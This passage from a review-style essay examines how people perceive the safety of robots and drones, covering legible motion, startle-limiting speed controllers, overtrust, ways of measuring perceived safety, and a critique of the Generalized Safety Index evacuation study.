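Studies also disagree about whether a drone's height matters. *Exploring personal space in human-drone interaction* found that a drone's height changed the distance people would accept, but its direction did not. Duncan and Murphy had earlier found no significant difference in comfort between drones at 1.52 m and 2.13 m. Neither study used a free-flying drone. The first simulated one as a sphere in augmented reality, and Duncan and Murphy mounted theirs on a platform attached to the ceiling.

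### Predictable and legible motion

Predictable motion matches what a person who knows the goal expects, while legible motion lets a person infer the goal early. Pagliarani and colleagues express both as probabilities. For a complete path $\xi$ made up of $N$ steps towards a goal $g$, predictability is

$$M_{pred} = \frac{1}{N}\log p(\xi \mid g),$$

where $p$ is the probability that an observer who knew the goal would give to that path. Legibility reverses the question and asks how probable the observer thinks the true goal is, given the motion so far:

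$$M_{leg} = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\,p(g \mid \xi_{0:t})\,dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $T$ is the duration of the motion and $\xi_{0:t}$ is the part the observer has seen by time $t$. The weight $w(t)$ decreases over time, so an early correct guess counts more than a late one.

Suppose an arm is reaching for the left of two cups. If it moves straight there, an observer might put the probability that it is heading for the left cup at 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 at four successive moments. If it swings wide to the left first, the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. If legibility is the weighted average of these probabilities, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.64 and the wide one 0.85. But an observer who already knew the arm was going to the left cup would expect it to go straight there, so the wide path is less predictable.

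Howell and colleagues compared a predictable arm motion, which went straight to a block, with a legible one, which first lined up with the block's column and then moved along it. The students didn't know in advance which block the arm would take. Legibility made no detectable difference to their comfort, contrary to earlier work the paper cites. The team chose the legible path because the grid on the table was easy to see, so that path may not have been much easier to read than the direct one.

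Legibility did affect how people worked. Unexpectedly, students in the early rounds stood idle longer when the legible arm moved slowly than when it moved fast. When the arm took the straight path, its speed made little difference to their idle time. Howell and colleagues speculate that the slow detour confused people, who paused to work out what the arm was doing. People may therefore find the clue in the arm's movement harder to recognise when it is spread over more time.

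A person can know where a robot is going without knowing how it will get there. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot with an obvious goal can still jitter or change its route abruptly. They suggest that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials.

### Size, sound and advance warning

Rubagotti and colleagues describe a study in which the perceived threat from a robot's size was among the main influences on whether people trusted industrial arms not to hurt them. The number of robots may matter too. In Abioye and colleagues' experiment, adding a second drone increased the distance at which people felt comfortable by about a metre, but only five people took part in that comparison.

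Noise can make people object to a drone that is far too distant to hit them. Acharya and colleagues' participants said that noise and wind from the propellers reduced their comfort. Ramos-Romero and colleagues, cited by Abioye and colleagues, estimated that a drone 2.1 m across would have to stay 111–179 m from a building's façade to meet sleep guidelines, depending on its speed. *The Effects of Natural Sounds and Proxemic Distances* added birdsong or rain to a domestic drone's noise at three distances. The added sounds affected how the 56 participants perceived the drone, although they did not make a collision less likely.

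Sound can help people keep track of a robot they can't see. Participants wearing robotic arms often accepted the arms moving behind their backs if they could hear a soft hum, but most still wanted them to stay about an arm's length away. A silent motor might have made them more anxious.

Arai and colleagues found that announcing an industrial arm's movements in advance significantly reduced mental strain. Letting people start the movements may work even better, because it gives them some control as well as a warning. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment by Pollak and colleagues in which people either started each of a robot's operations or let it run on its own. People had lower heart rates and felt better able to cope when they started the operations.

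A robot can also warn people through its motion. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study liked an arm to pause briefly before it entered a sensitive area, then move in purposefully. One said the short pause helped them brace. But people disliked an arm that hovered for too long, because they couldn't tell why it was waiting.

### Objections that are not about danger

People also reject motion that they don't expect to hurt them. In interviews after Wojciechowska and colleagues' drone experiment, 85% of participants said they had felt completely safe, even though the closest flights had made people less comfortable.

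Some of these objections are about intrusion. One person wearing the robotic arms said that a touch on the torso would cross too many boundaries, and another wanted an arm to do its job without crowding them. Zhou and colleagues had padded the arms and limited their speed, but those measures don't make contact with the chest welcome.

Other objections are about manners. Some people thought the small humanoid was unfriendly when it leaned away from them, but the lean had no significant effect on how close they stood. In Lopez and colleagues' study, a larger clearance seemed to make the arm look slightly more polite, but the result was too weak to rely on.

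Drones also raise privacy concerns. One participant in Wojciechowska and colleagues' study felt that the drone was looking at and filming them. Flying it more slowly would not address this concern, and moving it farther away might not help much, since a camera still works at 5 m.

People may also feel that a robot is making demands on them. About two thirds of the people in that experiment thought the drone was trying to communicate, and one thought it wanted something when it hovered. A workshop robot arm that waits beside someone with the next part could make them feel hurried. The quiz robot described earlier hurried people and made them feel less safe, but mainly by demanding answers aloud. None of these studies tested whether motion alone can have the same effect.

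These objections are often hard to tell apart. Abioye and colleagues' participants sat behind a safety net and wore goggles, but still reported discomfort when the drone came within 2 m. They may have distrusted the net, or disliked the noise, the wind or being watched. The workshop could put a clear screen between the woman and the robot. If she trusted the screen and still wanted the robot switched off, a possible collision would not be her only objection.

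### The cost of slowing down or backing off

The obvious remedies, slowing the robot down or keeping it further away, can make it much less useful. A robot that stays 2 m from people, as Arai and colleagues recommend for an industrial arm, can't hand anyone a part. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid people may stop or withdraw so often that they can't collaborate.

Braking earlier would at least show the woman that the robot was going to stop. If it began to slow down 2 m away and braked gently to a stop at 0.5 m, she would have much longer to see it slowing, but each delivery would take 9 s to approach from 3.5 m instead of about 6.2 s.

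A robot that slows down to reduce people's uncertainty can also increase it. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, giving way, changing its plan or failing. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said, "Creeping makes me nervous." Rubagotti and colleagues describe a study by Koert and colleagues in which 25 people worked with a robot arm that adapted to their movements by changing either its path or its timing. One group thought the version that changed its timing was safe, and another thought it was unsafe.

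A robot arm that speeds up to get out of the way, as Lopez and colleagues' did, looks more decisive, but it also needs a larger separation distance and any impact has more energy. To allow for this, their controller planned only movements that would bring the arm to rest before a collision. Raising the speed without this safeguard, just to make a robot look confident, would reduce physical safety.

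Some changes involve smaller trade-offs. Gao and colleagues calculated that a humanoid could approach to within 1.10 m of a person if it lowered its arms on the way, but that more than one person in five would probably stop it before that point if its arms were fully extended. Howell and colleagues' results suggest giving a robot and a newcomer separate areas of the table, although that rules out tasks where both must work on the same object.

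Keeping a robot at a distance doesn't reassure everyone. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) compared drones that carried screens close to pedestrians with drones that projected signals onto the road from further away. People who preferred the projections worried less about their physical safety when the drone was further away, but others felt safer with it close by, so moving it back for everyone would probably have made some people feel less safe crossing.

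## How fear and false confidence change the physical danger

People act on the danger they perceive, and what they do changes their chance of getting hurt. The formula for separation distance assumes a person approaches at a fixed speed. But a real person may jerk her hand when a robot startles her, or lean in close because it has never hurt anyone. Either reaction can raise the physical risk even if the robot moves exactly as before.

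### Flinching

Suppose a robot arm beside the woman in the workshop moves suddenly while she is trimming a part with a knife. If she flinches, the knife may slip or her elbow may hit the corner of the bench. The arm never touches her, so limiting the force of a collision would not prevent the injury.

A flinch can also carry her hand into the arm. The spring model behind power and force limiting gives a peak force of $F = v\sqrt{mk}$, where $v$ is the closing speed, $m$ the combined mass and $k$ the stiffness. With the 4 kg and 25,000 N/m used earlier, an arm moving at 0.4 m/s would press on a still hand with about 126 N, below the illustrative limit of 150 N. If her hand jerked towards the arm at 1 m/s, the closing speed would be 1.4 m/s and the force about 443 N.

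Engineers can allow for flinches by assuming that a person might make the worst possible movement at any moment, but the robot may then have to stay so far away that close work becomes impractical. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) instead tried to make flinches rarer, using a controller that slows a robot arm to a speed that people nearby are likely to expect.

The first step was to find out when people react. Twenty-nine people sat facing a robot arm and answered a quiz on a tablet, which occupied them roughly as much as assembly work would. The arm traced squares some way off, then moved straight towards them and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet. In one set of runs, it moved at 0.25 m/s. In another, its speed ranged from 0.55 m/s when it stopped furthest from the tablet to 1 m/s when it stopped closest.

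Two people watched the videos separately and noted signs of startle or surprise, including jerking shoulders, freezing, leaning away, rapid blinks and raised eyebrows. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

For each combination of speed and distance, Kirschner and colleagues calculated the share of approaches that produced a reaction. They set the acceptable share at 15% and drew a straight line showing how fast the arm could go at each distance without exceeding it. The speeds they later used fit the line

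$$v_{EMU} = 0.03 + 1.5\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres and $v_{EMU}$ is the speed limit in metres per second.

The controller combines this limit with one from an earlier system, the Safe Motion Unit, which uses data from collision experiments. That system works out how fast the arm can go without injuring the part of the body at risk, given the arm's effective mass and the shape of the surface that would hit it. Within 30 cm of the person, the arm moves at

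$$v = \min(v_{task},\ v_{injury},\ v_{EMU}),$$

where $v_{task}$ is the speed the task calls for and $v_{injury}$ is the injury limit. Beyond 30 cm, only the first two apply. If the task called for 0.6 m/s and the injury limit were 0.47 m/s, the arm would move at 0.47 m/s when it was 40 cm away and at about 0.26 m/s when it was 15 cm away.

Eleven people then repeated the quiz with the controller switched on. The table shows how often each of the two video coders saw a reaction.

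| Distance | Speed limit | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues report that the method worked at five of the six distances. By the first coder's count it worked at four, although the coders disagreed about only one reaction at 5 cm. At the closest distance, about 4 cm from people's fingertips, the arm moved at 3 cm per second and people still reacted to at least a quarter of approaches. The arm had never moved slower than 25 cm per second in the first experiment, so the speed limits for 10 cm and closer were extrapolations. People may also react to an arm that close however slowly it moves. The paper gives no results for these eleven people without the controller,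 so they may have stayed calm at longer distances partly because they were less easily startled than other people.

The first approach, which nobody was expecting, produced significantly more signs of startle and surprise than later ones. Kirschner and colleagues left it out when they calculated the limits. The 15% target therefore applies to people who know the arm will come towards them, and a visitor who doesn't know would probably react more often.

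The study didn't measure injuries or how far people's hands moved. The reactions in the table include blinks, which can't put a hand into a gripper, so dangerous movements must be rarer than the reactions counted there. The controller also doesn't soften a collision caused by a flinch, because neither of its limits accounts for a hand moving towards the arm. The experiments support the claim that designers can predict and reduce startle in one setting. It is reasonable to think that this prevents injuries, but the study didn't test it.

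### Coming closer

People can quickly become confident around a robot. Howell and colleagues found that after about 30 minutes with a robot arm, students paused less and more often moved at the same time as it. The arm never failed or suddenly changed how it moved, so the students had no chance to learn what it would do when something went wrong.

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers worked with two linked robot arms. One dancer guided the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied its movements beside her partner. In an early session, the partner kept her eyes on the arm. Two months later, the dancer guided the first arm with her eyes shut while her partner crouched under the second arm with her back to it. The arm swung down and its gripper briefly hit the partner's back, and she ducked. The colleague holding the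 emergency stop looked distressed but didn't press it, because she thought the dancer was taking the risk deliberately.

Benford and colleagues treat this as skill rather than false confidence. The dancer said she had sensed how the arm was moving and knew when to drop to her knee. She could probably read the arm's movements better than a newcomer, but neither her skill nor the person supervising her prevented the contact.

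In the same workshop, someone played a recorded movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off. The arm came close to the dancer's thigh before a supervisor stopped it. The team had added the cushions for safety, but the cushions may have made it harder to get away. The dancer wasn't performing or ready to move, so knowing how to dance with the arm was little help. The team picked these examples from 60 video clips, so the examples cannot show how often familiarity leads to contact.

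Driving studies can measure confidence more directly, because it affects how closely people follow another car. In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019) put drivers at the back of a line of three cars. The middle car was either an automated Chevy Bolt or a human-driven car. According to Rubagotti and colleagues, the nine participants drove closer to the automated car and gave less weight to the risk of a crash. Smooth braking by the car ahead may justify some of that, but the follower's safety also depends on her own reaction time, which the automated car doesn't shorten. At 60 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react travels 17 m before she starts to brake.

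In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020), ten drivers followed an automated car that was only sometimes recognisable as automated. When they could recognise it, some drivers behaved as if they trusted the technology, some as if they distrusted it, and others drove as usual. When they couldn't, their driving did not differ significantly from when they followed a human driver. Ten drivers are too few to rule out a small difference, but the results suggest that people were responding to their beliefs about the car rather than to how it drove.

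Neither study shows that drivers in general follow automated vehicles more closely. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), how closely people followed the vehicle ahead varied far more between drivers than between types of vehicle. An average could therefore hide a few drivers who take much larger risks.

Leaving a shorter gap isn't always a mistake either. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo automated cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of a Waymo and 9.57 m in front of a human driver, and the difference remained when the researchers compared cars travelling at similar speeds. But only 9.1% of drivers left less than 5 m in front of a Waymo, against 14.4% in front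 of a human driver. The researchers suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that always gives way, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. If the second explanation is right, they would be judging the danger more accurately, as long as the car does brake.

### Checking less carefully

People who trust a robot may also supervise it less carefully while believing that they are doing the job properly. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small window over each board to see it sharply, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked first.

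The robot correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds but missed five of the 24 in the fourth. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students checking after the robot found 3.3 and so overlooked about twice as many. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a factory couldn't detect the problem by asking workers whether they had been careful or by tracking where they looked.

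The robot could still have improved the overall result. If students working alone had missed defects at the same rate throughout, they would have overlooked about 15 of the 96, while the robot and a student together missed fewer than two. But a supervisor beside a moving arm has to catch the rare failure that could injure someone, and the students got worse at catching rare failures. Physical danger might have kept them more alert, but the experiment involved none.

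Danger doesn't necessarily make people sceptical of a robot's advice. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers had told them its advice could be wrong, and it was in fact random. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), many people were likely to follow a healthcare robot's recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction, whether the robot's communication had low or high transparency. These experiments concern advice rather than movement, but they suggest that generally reminding people that robots make mistakes may not be enough to keep them careful.

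### Matching perceived risk to physical risk

Designers should therefore aim to make perceived risk rise and fall with physical risk. Making people more comfortable is an improvement if they are more frightened than the danger warrants, or if the designer has also made the robot safer. Otherwise it may bring them closer to a hazard.

Rubagotti and colleagues describe two drone studies that show the difference between justified and false confidence. Abtahi and colleagues covered a drone's propellers with a light frame and mesh. Everyone who used the guarded drone came within 0.45 m of it and more than half touched it, while only 42% of those who used an unguarded drone came that close. The guard gave people a good reason to come closer because it kept their fingers away from the blades. Yeh and colleagues gave a drone a rounded guard, a face on a screen and a spoken greeting. People let it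 come about 30% closer than a square drone with no face or voice. The face and greeting couldn't have made a collision less harmful, so any extra closeness they produced was not justified by greater safety.

A useful signal has to differ between safe and unsafe situations. Suppose the workshop robot's sensors fail to detect the woman on one pass in 100. The factory fits a light that comes on during 99% of the passes when they have detected her and 5% of those when they haven't. If the light stays dark, the probability that the robot hasn't detected her is

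$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.49.$$

If the light comes on, the probability falls from one in 100 to about one in 2,000. She now has a reason to step back when the light is off and to keep working when it is on. A smiling face that appeared on every pass would leave the probability at one in 100, however much it reassured her.

To check whether perceived risk matches physical risk, designers could compare what people do when the robot is working properly with what they do when it has a fault that cannot hurt them. They can't check this by asking people how much they trust the robot. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, people's trust fell after a block of trials without errors and then rose after they experienced failures.

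### Warnings and frightening motion

Frightening people would be a poor way to prevent injuries caused by false confidence. If the workshop robot lunged at anyone who leaned in too close, they would probably flinch while already within its reach. The lunge would also give them no information about a failed sensor or a wet floor. Some people would become afraid of the robot even when it was safe, while others would get used to the lunges and ignore them.

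A warning can make people more careful without the robot's movement having to surprise them. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment by Szafir and colleagues in which signals such as lights showed 16 participants where a drone was about to fly. The participants understood the signals, which also made them feel safer. A sudden siren could still startle someone, so designers should count startle reactions to a warning, as Kirschner and colleagues counted reactions to the arm.

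A robot can also warn people through its resistance to touch. The dancers' robot arms froze without notice whenever a movement exceeded the manufacturer's limits. The dancers tried wiggling an arm to find the limit, but couldn't reliably tell when they were getting close to it. Benford and colleagues propose that an arm should resist more strongly as it nears a limit, so that people can learn where the limit is before the arm stops.

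Warnings may also make people uneasy, and designers have a duty to limit stress. But this unease can end when the hazard does, unlike the fear caused by a robot's lunge, and the warning gives people a chance to act. The robot's braking can provide the same information. If it slows early whenever it detects someone, people can learn that a robot that hasn't slowed may not have detected them.

People don't always notice or use a signal. In an experiment by Clamann and colleagues, described by Rubagotti and colleagues, 55 pedestrians decided whether to cross in front of a van they believed was automated. Messages on a screen at the front of the van did not significantly affect their decisions, and they most often named distance as the information they needed. The workshop robot's separation distance should therefore be long enough to protect the woman even if she misses every warning.

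## Measuring how safe one person feels

Designers who want perceived risk to match physical risk have to measure both. Rubagotti and colleagues sort the ways of measuring perceived safety into four kinds: questionnaires, physiological signals, observations of behaviour, and devices that people operate while the robot moves. If researchers used these methods to study the woman in the workshop, they might find disagreement between what she remembered feeling, how her body reacted, what she did, and how she said she felt from moment to moment.

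### Questionnaires

Most of the studies that Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed used questionnaires, and several used nothing else, probably because questionnaires are cheap. The Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, measures perceived safety with three pairs of words. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists them as anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm and quiescent–surprised, and people rate themselves from 1 to 5 between the two words in each pair. Someone completely at ease would answer 5, 5 and 1, because the third pair puts the calm word first. A researcher who forgot to reverse the third score would calculate an average of 3.7 instead of 5. Some people may also not know what "quiescent" means.

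Other questionnaires separate unease from danger more clearly. The Perceived Danger Scale has 12 items, according to the HRI Scale Database. Some measure how nervous, anxious or stressed a person felt, and others measure how exposed they were to physical injury. Someone who dislikes having a robot watch them might score high on the first group and low on the second. The Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale measures what people think of robots in general, so it can help researchers tell whether someone disliked the robot in the study or already disliked all robots.

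Bartneck and colleagues note that people can fill in a questionnaire only after the experience, and may then give whatever answer seems socially acceptable. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) had people walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide, and says their ratings were probably too favourable because they had volunteered. The scale ran from 1 for the most dangerous encounter to 5 for the most comfortable, so someone who found the robot harmless but unpleasant had no obvious number to choose.

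Researchers also tend to make up their own questions. Bartneck and colleagues compare this to a psychologist building a voltmeter, which no engineer would trust without testing it. A common test for a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale. The usual minimum is 0.7. Even with a high alpha, the items could all be measuring comfort when the researcher wanted to measure danger.

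A long questionnaire is tiring to repeat, so Howell and colleagues asked the students to rate their comfort on a single slider from 0 to 10 after each of the 12 rounds with the robot arm. They calculated each student's average comfort and the change from one round to the next, $c(k) - c(k-1)$, where $c(k)$ is the comfort rating after round $k$. A student who gives ratings of 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one who gives 2, 8 and 5, but the second student's comfort rose by six points and then fell by three. Because students gave only one rating per round, the ratings can't show which part of the arm's movement changed their comfort.

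### Physiological signals

Researchers can use sensors to record a person's reaction during the encounter without asking her anything. They have measured heart rate, breathing, skin conductance, pupil size and the activity of the muscle that pulls the eyebrows into a frown. People can't deliberately change most of these signals to please an experimenter. Skin conductance responds faster than heart rate, but tensing a muscle also affects it, so it is hard to use when someone is working with her hands.

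These signals show arousal (how strongly a person is reacting) better than valence (whether the feeling is pleasant). Bartneck and colleagues note that skin conductance and heart rate can't distinguish anger from joy. Rubagotti and colleagues describe two attempts by Kulic and Croft to overcome this problem with people watching a robot arm. In the first, Kulic and Croft applied one set of rules to everyone's heart rate, skin conductance and frown muscle activity. The rules recognised medium and high arousal acceptably but failed on valence, because frown muscle activity is a good guide to people's feelings when they look at unpleasant pictures but not when they watch a moving robot. In the second, they trained a separate statistical model for each person, and these models could also estimate valence. They also found that they needed to know whether the person was paying attention to the robot,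 since something else in the room might have caused the reaction.

Even with good sensors, a physiological signal may have little to do with how safe a person feels. Akalin and colleagues cite an experiment by Nonaka and colleagues that found no relationship between heart rate and people's sense of security. In Akalin and colleagues' own quiz experiment, however, physiological signals predicted safety ratings better than facial expressions did. Most physiological studies involve industrial arms, probably because people can sit still beside them. Rubagotti and colleagues found hardly any with mobile robots or drones.

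A signal can still be useful for adjusting a robot. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) describes an assembly experiment in which a robot matched its speed to the worker's. This reduced stress, as measured by electrocardiogram, and production stayed high. The experimenters cautioned that stress is subjective and that the electrocardiogram might have missed part of what people felt.

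### Behaviour

Researchers can also measure behaviour, such as how far someone stands from the robot, how long they pause, or how often they look at it. People who feel safe tend to check a robot less often. These reactions can happen within a second, and researchers can record them without interrupting the task. For example, a camera can capture when someone steps back and how far.

Someone has to interpret the recordings. Howell and colleagues labelled 452 videos by hand, marking when students paused although they could have continued. Two members of the team labelled some of the same videos and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86). This shows that they could recognise a pause, but not that they knew why the student had paused. A student might stop because the robot arm frightens him or because he has dropped a nut. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, since a frightened person may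 stay where she is because her job requires it.

### Devices people operate during the motion

Rubagotti and colleagues describe two hand-operated devices that let people report their feelings as they change. Zoghbi and colleagues adapted a joystick so that people could report their emotions beside a robot arm. Koay and colleagues built a hand-held slider, with a sad face at one end and a happy face at the other, for reporting comfort near a mobile robot. By matching the readings to the robot's position, they found that people were uncomfortable when it moved behind them, blocked their path or headed towards them.

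The delay is only as long as the person takes to notice a feeling and move the control, but a busy person may forget to move it. Howell and colleagues rejected hand-held devices because their students needed both hands and had to concentrate on the bolts. A hand-held device would cause the same problem in the workshop if the woman were trimming a part with a knife.

The device may also change how safe she feels. A button that stops the robot measures the distance she will accept, but it also gives her control she wouldn't have in ordinary work, so she might let the robot come closer. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing how she reacts when the button stops the robot with how she reacts when it only records her discomfort.

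### The Generalized Safety Index

None of these measurements specifies what a robot should do at a particular distance and speed. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) tried to connect the measurements to the robot's behaviour by adding a personal adjustment to a formula for physical safety. The formula, the Generalized Safety Index, comes from the same team's earlier paper, *FRESHR-GSI* (2025). It gives each person the robot detects a safety score from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safe).

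The first step is to calculate

$$q = \frac{d - D_{min} - s\,\dfrac{v^2}{2A}}{D_{max} - D_{min}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between robot and person, $v$ is how fast that distance is changing, and $A$ is the fastest the robot can brake. The term $v^2/2A$ is the distance it needs to stop. The sign $s$ is $+1$ when the gap is closing and $-1$ when it is growing, so the formula takes the stopping distance off for an approaching robot and adds it on for a departing one. $D_{min}$ is the closest the robot should come, for instance 0.46 m, where Hall's intimate zone ends. $D_{max}$ is the distance beyond which the person counts as safe, for instance 3.7 m, where his public zone begins.

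The index is then

$$GSI = q^{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the personal exponent. The paper limits the result to between 0 and 1 after applying the exponent. In practice a program has to limit $q$ first, because a negative number usually has no real value when raised to a fractional power.

Suppose a robot is 1.5 m from someone, is approaching at 0.75 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is 0.28 m, so $q = (1.5 - 0.46 - 0.28)/3.24 \approx 0.23$. The table shows how the exponent changes the index, and how close the same robot could come before the index dropped to 0.5.

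| Exponent $\rho$ | Index at 1.5 m | Distance at which the index is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.04 m |
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.36 m |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3.03 m |

A robot programmed to slow down when the index falls below 0.5 would travel 1.3 m further before slowing with an exponent of 0.29 than with an exponent of 1. *FRESHR-GSI* recommends exponents below 1 for people who are already comfortable around robots and above 1 for more cautious control.

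The exponent can't represent every kind of preference. It changes how quickly the index falls, but at this speed the index reaches zero at 0.74 m for everyone. If the woman in the workshop felt perfectly safe until a robot came within a metre and then very unsafe, no exponent would describe her well. Changing $D_{min}$ would describe her better.

The index also leaves out some factors described as important in earlier sections. The version that Pandey and colleagues fitted ignores the direction of approach, although *FRESHR-GSI* has another version that includes it. When the workshop robot passes the seated woman at 1.2 m, the distance between them is momentarily constant, so the index is again 0.23. This is the same score as for a robot heading for her at 0.75 m/s from 1.5 m away, though many people would probably find the direct approach more alarming.

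A high index also doesn't mean that the robot can stop in time. The formula doesn't include the robot's reaction time or allow for a person who suddenly starts walking. If the person in the example might walk at 1.6 m/s, and the robot had the same reaction time and margin as the workshop robot, the required separation distance would be 1.82 m. The robot would already be too close at 1.5 m, whether the index was 0.05 or 0.66.

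### Fitting the exponent to one person

To find someone's exponent, Pandey and colleagues compared her safety ratings with the distances and speeds that the robot had recorded. They assumed that each rating equalled the index plus a random error with a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood then selects the exponent that makes the observed ratings most probable, by maximising

$$\ell(\rho) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - GSI_i(\rho)\bigr)^2.$$

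Here $y_i$ is the person's $i$th rating, converted to the same scale as the index, $GSI_i(\rho)$ is the index calculated for that encounter, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors. Since $\sigma$ doesn't depend on $\rho$, this is the same as minimizing the squared differences between the ratings and the index.

A single rating is enough to calculate the exponent. If the woman gave the approach in the example a score equivalent to 0.5, her exponent would satisfy $0.234^{\rho} = 0.5$, so $\rho = \ln 0.5/\ln 0.234 \approx 0.48$. With several ratings, the best exponent usually matches none of them exactly.

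Two things can make the estimate unreliable. If she gives every approach the top score, the best exponent is zero, and the index stays at 1 almost until the robot reaches its minimum distance. If she only sees the robot from far away, $q$ is close to 1 and the exponent hardly affects the index. With $q$ at 0.95, an exponent of 0.29 gives an index of 0.99 and an exponent of 2 gives 0.90, so a small change in her rating could move the estimated exponent from one to the other.

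### The evacuation experiment

Pandey and colleagues tested the index in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 people, mostly psychology and computer science students, whose average age was 20. Thirty-one played casualties, and a wheeled robot collected them and carried them along an 11 m route. The other 30 stood along the route as bystanders. The robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s, or a hidden operator steered it at 0.5 m/s. Each person did two trials of each mode, in random order, and filled in a questionnaire after each one.

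The researchers fitted one exponent per person across all three modes. They used casualties' ratings of the robot's approach and bystanders' ratings of its journey from the casualty towards them.

| | Casualties | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Highest exponent | 1.20 | 2.87 |
| Mean index using fitted exponents | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| General safety rating (1–7) | 4.23 | 5.46 |
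| Safety rating in first and second trials (1–5) | 3.58, 4.11 | 4.29, 4.30 |
| Index in first and second trials | 0.88, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.94 |

Casualties reported feeling less safe than bystanders, and Pandey and colleagues say so in their conclusion. But they also interpret the casualties' low exponents as tolerance of a close robot, and suggest that casualties felt safer because they expected it to come near. In their discussion, they refer to higher index values for casualties, although their results show lower ones.

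The distances may explain how people who felt less safe could have lower exponents. The robot had to drive right up to a casualty, so $q$ would have been low. A casualty who rated an approach at 0.66 when $q$ was 0.23 would get an exponent of 0.29. A bystander who rated an approach at 0.9 when $q$ was 0.9 would get an exponent of 1, despite feeling safer. The exponent measures how far someone's rating departs from the formula, so comparing the exponents of people who saw the robot at different distances doesn't show who felt safer.

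$D_{min}$ also affects the result. *FRESHR-GSI* suggests setting it to zero when the robot has to transport the person, but *Integrating Perceptions* mentions no separate value for casualties. In the example, a minimum of zero would raise $q$ from 0.23 to 0.33, and the same rating of 0.66 would give an exponent of 0.38.

The results for repeated trials also conflict. Casualties' ratings rose by about half a point between the first and second trials, while their index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues conclude from the index that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe, but the ratings are more direct evidence and suggest the opposite. If each casualty had a single exponent for all six trials, as the method's description implies, the index could have fallen only because the robot's recorded distances or speeds changed.

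The index correlated with the general safety ratings at 0.51 for casualties and 0.45 for bystanders, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation among casualties and a fifth among bystanders. Among casualties, it correlated more strongly with how relaxed they felt (0.69). However, the researchers had fitted the exponents to other ratings that the same people gave in the same trials. A better test would be to fit each person's exponent on some trials and use it to predict their ratings on the rest.

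Pandey and colleagues also looked for types of people, using an algorithm that groups similar values. It divided the casualties into four clusters, of 13, 11, 3 and 3 people, and the bystanders into five, of 12, 7, 4, 4 and 2, with one person in each role left unassigned. The researchers suggest that a robot could learn which type a new person belongs to instead of starting from scratch. That would save time, but these clusters are weak evidence for distinct types. Two of the bystander clusters had similar average index values, 0.89 and 0.86, and the smallest contained only two people. The researchers did not check whether people would fall into the same cluster on another day.

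The robot used an exponent of 1 for everyone throughout the experiment, and the researchers fitted personal values afterwards, so the study can't show that using those values would make anyone feel safer. A robot that used them would approach casualties less cautiously than bystanders, even though casualties already felt less safe. The exponent also combines how dangerous a person thinks the robot is with how much danger they will accept, and a robot may need a separate value for each.

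### Differences between people

Studies often find differences between groups, but these are seldom consistent enough to predict how one person will feel. For example, Rubagotti and colleagues describe a study by Walters and colleagues in which people who had worked with a mobile robot before approached to an average of 51 cm, while newcomers stopped at 73 cm. But in *Safe Spot* (2024), people who had met a four-legged robot in person rated it slightly less safe than people who had only seen it in videos (3.3 against 3.5). Some said that its sudden and inconsistent movements had lowered their confidence. Experience made no detectable difference to how much room people left when they met the robot head-on, so a researcher who measured only behaviour would have missed the difference in ratings.

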